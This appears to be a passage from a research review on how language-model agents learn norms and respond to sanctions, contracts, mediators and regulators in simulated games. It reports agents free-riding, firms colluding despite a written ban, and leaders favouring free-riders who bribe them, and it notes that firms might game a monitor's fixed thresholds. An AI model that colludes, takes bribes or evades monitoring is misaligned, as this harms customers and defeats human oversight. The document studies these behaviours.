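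The comparison covered four training tasks. In norm selection, the model reads the history of an episode and picks the norm from a list. In compliant action, it chooses an efficient next move that doesn't break the norm. In norm judgment, it decides whether another agent's proposed move would violate the norm. The fourth task mixes compliant action and norm judgment in equal parts.

The model wrote four answers to each question. The training method scored each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other three, then made answers with positive scores more likely. For example, if one answer was right and earned 1 point while the others earned nothing, the right answer scored +1 and each wrong one scored −⅓.

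| Training task | Accuracy on that task with new norms, before and after | Joint success in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 51 episodes |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 2 of 51 (3.9%) |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 1 of 51 (2.0%) |
| Norm judgment | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0 of 51 |
| Action and judgment together | 39.7% → 70.2% | 7 of 51 (13.7%) |

The model clearly learned the exercises, and this learning carried over to related norms, but very little carried over to the full game. The exercises leave out much of what makes the game hard. In norm selection, for instance, the right answer is already on the list, while a newcomer in the café has to come up with the rule. After training, the models still hardly changed their beliefs in response to what others did, and changed them only modestly even after their own violations.

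The best result, 13.7%, is also uncertain. Each test norm had three episodes, so the seven successes could come from as few as three norms, and each condition had only one training run. In three of the four conditions, training began with imitation of successful games played by other language models, so some of the gain over the original model may come from the imitation. Some may also come from the model getting better at running errands, since task success rose from 23.5% to 44.1%.

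A larger model might gain more from training. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles in which the player draws a path through a grid under hidden rules. On new puzzles with unfamiliar rules, the score of a 27-billion-parameter model rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100, while a 9-billion-parameter model didn't improve. The 4-billion-parameter model was smaller than both, so its weak result is little evidence of what training could do for a leading model.

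### Newer models and less convenient communities

Newer models have since replaced those in the main comparison and are much better at some related tasks. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists July 2026 scores of 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 score was probably too low, because The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reached 38.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% and GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

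Memory accounts for part of this progress. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% at the same effort setting when the system also preserved its reasoning between steps. A newcomer in *NormGym* has only a short record of recent steps and penalties, so a fuller memory might raise its score.

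The path-drawing puzzles are a reason for caution, because GPT-6 Astra solved 23% of the levels and the older Opus 5 solved 24% under identical conditions. As in the café, discovering the rules was the main obstacle. When Ning and colleagues told Opus 5 the rules of a separate set of puzzles, its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8. Neither the path-drawing puzzles nor ARC-AGI-3 has other agents to learn from, and nobody appears to have published *NormGym* scores for the newer models. Those models would probably do better than 55%, but it is unknown whether they would learn more from watching others.

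The café is easier than a real community in several ways. Every violation brings an immediate penalty that everyone can see. If other members noticed only one violation in five, an unpunished move would be much weaker evidence that the move was allowed, and a newcomer would have to weigh many observations instead of relying on one. The norm also never changes, so a model that stops learning after 50 steps loses little. It would lose much more if the community switched to a different door at step 100.

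The other agents follow a script, so they don't retaliate, make exceptions for a newcomer or explain what went wrong. They have no court or council the newcomer could ask. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can manage without an institution, but not whether they would look for one.

The newcomer also has no way to punish anyone, so the study can test whether it complies with a norm but not whether it chooses to enforce one, which is the second half of Hadfield's idea of normative competence. The closest test is the norm judgment exercise, in which the trained model recognised violations fairly well but did not have to act on them.

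## Language-model agents with institutions that punish

Some experiments with language models include an authority to consult, a way to punish others, or both. Language models have already been trained on text about chiefs, courts and fines, so unlike the agents trained with an altar, they don't need millions of steps to learn what a rule is. They still have to work out whose rules the group enforces, and they need a reason to help enforce them.

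### Learning which chieftain the villagers follow

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues placed an agent built on GPT-4 in a farming village with five kinds of fruit. At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow a script and criticise anyone who departs from their own practice. When the agent arrives, its only instruction is to "be a good citizen".

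The normative module consists of extra prompts to the model and a simple learning rule. Before a harvest, the agent prompts the model to predict whether the villagers would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. The agent keeps a weight for each chieftain, based on how well that chieftain's view has predicted the villagers' criticism. The learning rule is the weighted majority algorithm (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994).

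Suppose chieftains A, B and C call for apples, bananas and plums, and the villagers all follow B. Each chieftain starts with a weight of 1, and the agent halves the weight of any chieftain whose view wrongly predicts the villagers' reaction:

| The newcomer harvests | Villagers' reaction | Wrong chieftains | Weights of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Criticism | A | 0.5, 1, 1 |
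| Plums | Criticism | C | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Bananas | None | A and C | 0.25, 1, 0.25 |

After the apples, only A has lost weight, and B and C still have a weight of 1. After the bananas, B has two-thirds of the total weight and outvotes the other two combined. The method also works well with more chieftains. If one chieftain is always right, an agent that follows the weighted majority makes at most three wrong predictions with three chieftains and at most nine with sixteen.

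The researchers ran each condition three times and measured behaviour once it had settled, after four to eight steps. When there were several chieftains, the villagers followed one of them, and the agent with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time. The same model without the module often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it. In another experiment, the villagers ignored their only chieftain. The agent with the module still sometimes obeyed the chieftain when there was one villager, but almost never when there were five. The agent without the module often went on obeying.

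A newcomer that takes the villagers' criticism literally can learn the wrong rule. In one transcript, the villagers reject a chieftain's call for apples and urge one another to diversify the harvest, while nearly all of them pick bananas.

The agent might also have succeeded by copying its neighbours, who all harvested the same fruit. Experimenters could test this by having the chieftains change their announcements every few steps. An agent that had learned whom to follow would switch at once, while one that copied its neighbours would switch only after seeing what they picked. The experiment also does not address the motive to punish, because the researchers did not model what a harvest is worth or what a critic loses by criticising.

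### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents must spend tokens to sanction one another, and they can avoid sanctions by joining a different group. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses between a group whose members can sanction one another and a group whose members cannot. Each agent then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put in its group's pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Members of the sanctioning group get 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or removes 3 from them.

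If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute everything, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. But an agent that withholds its 20 tokens while the others contribute gets about 15 more than it would by contributing. The other six can cancel this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider.

The prompt explained the rules without setting a goal. The researchers tested four conventional models and several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran most of them five times, but o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once:

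| Model | Behaviour type | Joined the sanctioning group | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Increasingly cooperative | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Increasingly cooperative | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | No change | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
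| o3-mini, low effort | No change | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Unstable | 70.5% | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69% |

The increasingly cooperative models reached a high level of contributions and stayed there, while o1-mini's contributions drifted towards zero. The models in the "no change" group kept giving about half their tokens, and the unstable ones swung between cooperating and defecting. Joining the sanctioning group was not enough to make a model more cooperative, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined but its contribution barely changed.

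The agents' written justifications suggest why the reasoning models free-rode more. Agents that became more cooperative gave arguments about cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents that increasingly defected. The defecting agents cited equilibrium play 32 points more often and the gains from free-riding 28 points more often. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing was optimal because the group it had chosen had no means of enforcement. These justifications may not reveal what caused the agents' choices.

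The cooperative models rarely punished. Llama-3.3-70B punished about once for every 17 rewards, whereas people in the original version of the game punished more often than they rewarded. These models may have cooperated mainly because they were willing to contribute even without sanctions. Running the same models with only the sanction-free group would show how much the sanctions added to cooperation.

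### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), the smaller Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. In one-off social dilemmas, the newer models nearly always defected, whether they reasoned or not, and only GPT-4o often cooperated.

Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects more broadly that when the experimenter supplies the stakes in such experiments, the payoffs largely determine the outcome. It adds that even without a stated goal, a model will probably recognise a public goods game from its training data. This objection applies most strongly to claims about what models value, and matters less to a designer who wants to know which arrangements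 work for agents that pursue points.

Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of arrangement in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contribution game, a game of trust and the Traveler's Dilemma, a pricing game. The first arrangement is repetition, in which the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds. The second is reputation, in which players meet new partners but can see those partners' records. The other two are contracts and mediation, for which the models propose terms and then vote on them.

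In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator instead plays for anyone who delegates to it. It could cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates.

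The researchers scored each arrangement from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common:

| Arrangement | Score with all six models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 0.32 | – |
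| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four families can sustain cooperation among self-interested players, so the gaps reflect how well the models used them. Contracts are the easiest for a model to use, because the best move is obvious once a contract is in force. Reputation requires a model to judge a stranger, and the models cited uncertainty about other players in 58% of their decisions under it. No individual model learned anything, so the scores after selection reflect a different mix of models.

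With contracts and mediation, the agents also don't have to do the punishing themselves. The game transfers the payment automatically, and the mediator carries out its published plan, so the second-order free-rider problem never arises. A marketplace experiment in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) supports the same approach. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) report in *Guardrails Between Agents* that a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

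Agents that write their own rules may avoid sanctions altogether. *Internal vs. External* compares rules found by an automated outside search with rules that groups of language models agreed on in discussion. The search produced a rule requiring agents to punish anyone who contributed less than 10 tokens. The groups were reluctant to penalise their own members. One group adopted automatic deductions for low contributors, but the simulation did not carry them out.

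### A written ban and enforced penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared telling agents a rule with enforcing it. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much to produce of two products, and each product's price falls as its total output rises (a Cournot market). The firms can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product. Here, cooperation between the agents is the problem, because it raises prices for customers.

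One set of firms had no rule. A second set had a notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that the authorities might be monitoring. The third set faced an institution consisting of two ordinary programs. One program checked the public record of output for signs of collusion, such as heavy specialisation. The other applied published penalties that escalated from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and then to suspension from the market. Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could regain good standing.

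Deterrence requires pS to be at least Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence triggers penalties, and S is the expected loss when it does. If colluding adds $300 a round and triggers penalties half the time, the expected loss when penalties are triggered must be at least $600.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each condition. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

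| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded somewhat more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced the average grade for all six pairings. Reading the penalties was not enough to make the firms comply, and the institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

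The two rules differed in feedback as well as penalties. Under enforcement, each firm received a notice every round with its current status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the feedback achieved by itself. The grades are also based on specialisation and market concentration, which the institution monitors, so firms could have learned to avoid these particular signs while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

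The institution in this market resembles Cheang's regulator more than Hadfield and Weingast's boycott, because programs do the enforcing and neither firm has to give up anything to punish the other. The result supports enforcement based on public evidence, but it gives little evidence about whether language models would do the enforcing.

### Does cooperation outlast the institution?

An agent may cooperate only because an institution is watching, or it may have learned a disposition to cooperate that persists after the institution is gone. None of the experiments above tests the second possibility. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents leave the sanctioning group, but did not abolish it. Tewolde and colleagues compared games with and without each arrangement, but did not remove an arrangement from agents that had used it. The experiments with villages and regulated markets did not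 remove the chieftains or the penalties either.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation persists, but with good examples instead of an institution. Groups of ten agents played a contribution game for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, except that some groups included one or two bots that always contributed everything. Without bots, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one bot they stayed roughly level, and with two they rose.

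Each language-model agent then played a single round with nine strangers and no bots, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. The number of bots in its old group had no significant effect on how much it gave. This suggests the agents had adapted to generous groups without becoming more generous themselves. However, the summary may have left out much of what they had learned. An agent also cannot gain by encouraging others to contribute later when there is only one round.

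A similar test for institutions would need a comparison group that never had an institution. Suppose agents contribute 18 tokens under an institution, 12 after the experimenters remove it, and 9 if they never had it. Then 3 of the 9 extra tokens, or a third of the increase, remain after the removal. The experimenters should announce the removal, because agents that didn't know about it might keep contributing to avoid punishment.

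The model doesn't change in these experiments, so whatever an agent learns during a game exists only in its prompt and notes. A more lasting disposition would probably require training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on an institution's warnings, fines and recoveries, but leave this to future work.

Hadfield's aim requires agents to seek out and support the local institution, but not to cooperate where none exists. To test this, experimenters could move an agent from one village to another with different chieftains and see whether it identified the right chieftain faster than a newcomer with no experience of the first village. They would also have to penalise the agent for criticising offenders and see whether it still did so.

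### When enforcement does harm

Punishment can use up the gains from cooperation. In the game with two groups, each punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Full cooperation creates 84 more tokens per round than no cooperation, so 21 punishments in a round, or three per agent, would cancel that gain. If the targets retaliate, a few mistakes could lead to that many punishments.

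Recent experiments give these worries some support. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, gave one language model in each group the power to fine the others. Some of these leaders set fines so badly that their groups lost some of the gains from cooperation, and others were more lenient towards free-riders who offered them private payments. Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a simulated town to test their own company's product. Sanctions there did not change the main offender's behaviour, and agents that reported crimes became targets afterwards.

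An institution can also entrench a bad rule. The normative module would help a newcomer obey that rule, since the module measures only whom the villagers follow. Cooperation may also benefit the agents at the expense of outsiders, as when firms divide a market. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

Advocates of institutional design accept much of this. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) lists costly enforcement, punishment cascades and failures of repair among the problems to solve. It argues that well-behaved individual agents can still exhaust shared resources such as tools and computing capacity, so researchers must evaluate models together with the institutions that govern them. It calls for institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible,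 rather than for more punishment, and proposes testing different ways of enforcing rules and repairing cooperation.

This works well against excessive punishment, because a fine that grows in steps and ends when behaviour improves does less damage after a mistake than permanent exclusion. It works less well against bad rules. A group can reverse every individual sanction and still keep the rule behind them, so somebody also needs the power to change the rule. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues note in slides about the position paper that some human institutions have been coercive regimes, and argue that people should have a say in an institution's values as long as they bear the consequences. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) likewise reserves authority over collective objectives and acceptable risks for humans. This leaves open which humans should have that authority,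 and how they would notice when a rule that the agents enforce smoothly no longer serves its purpose.
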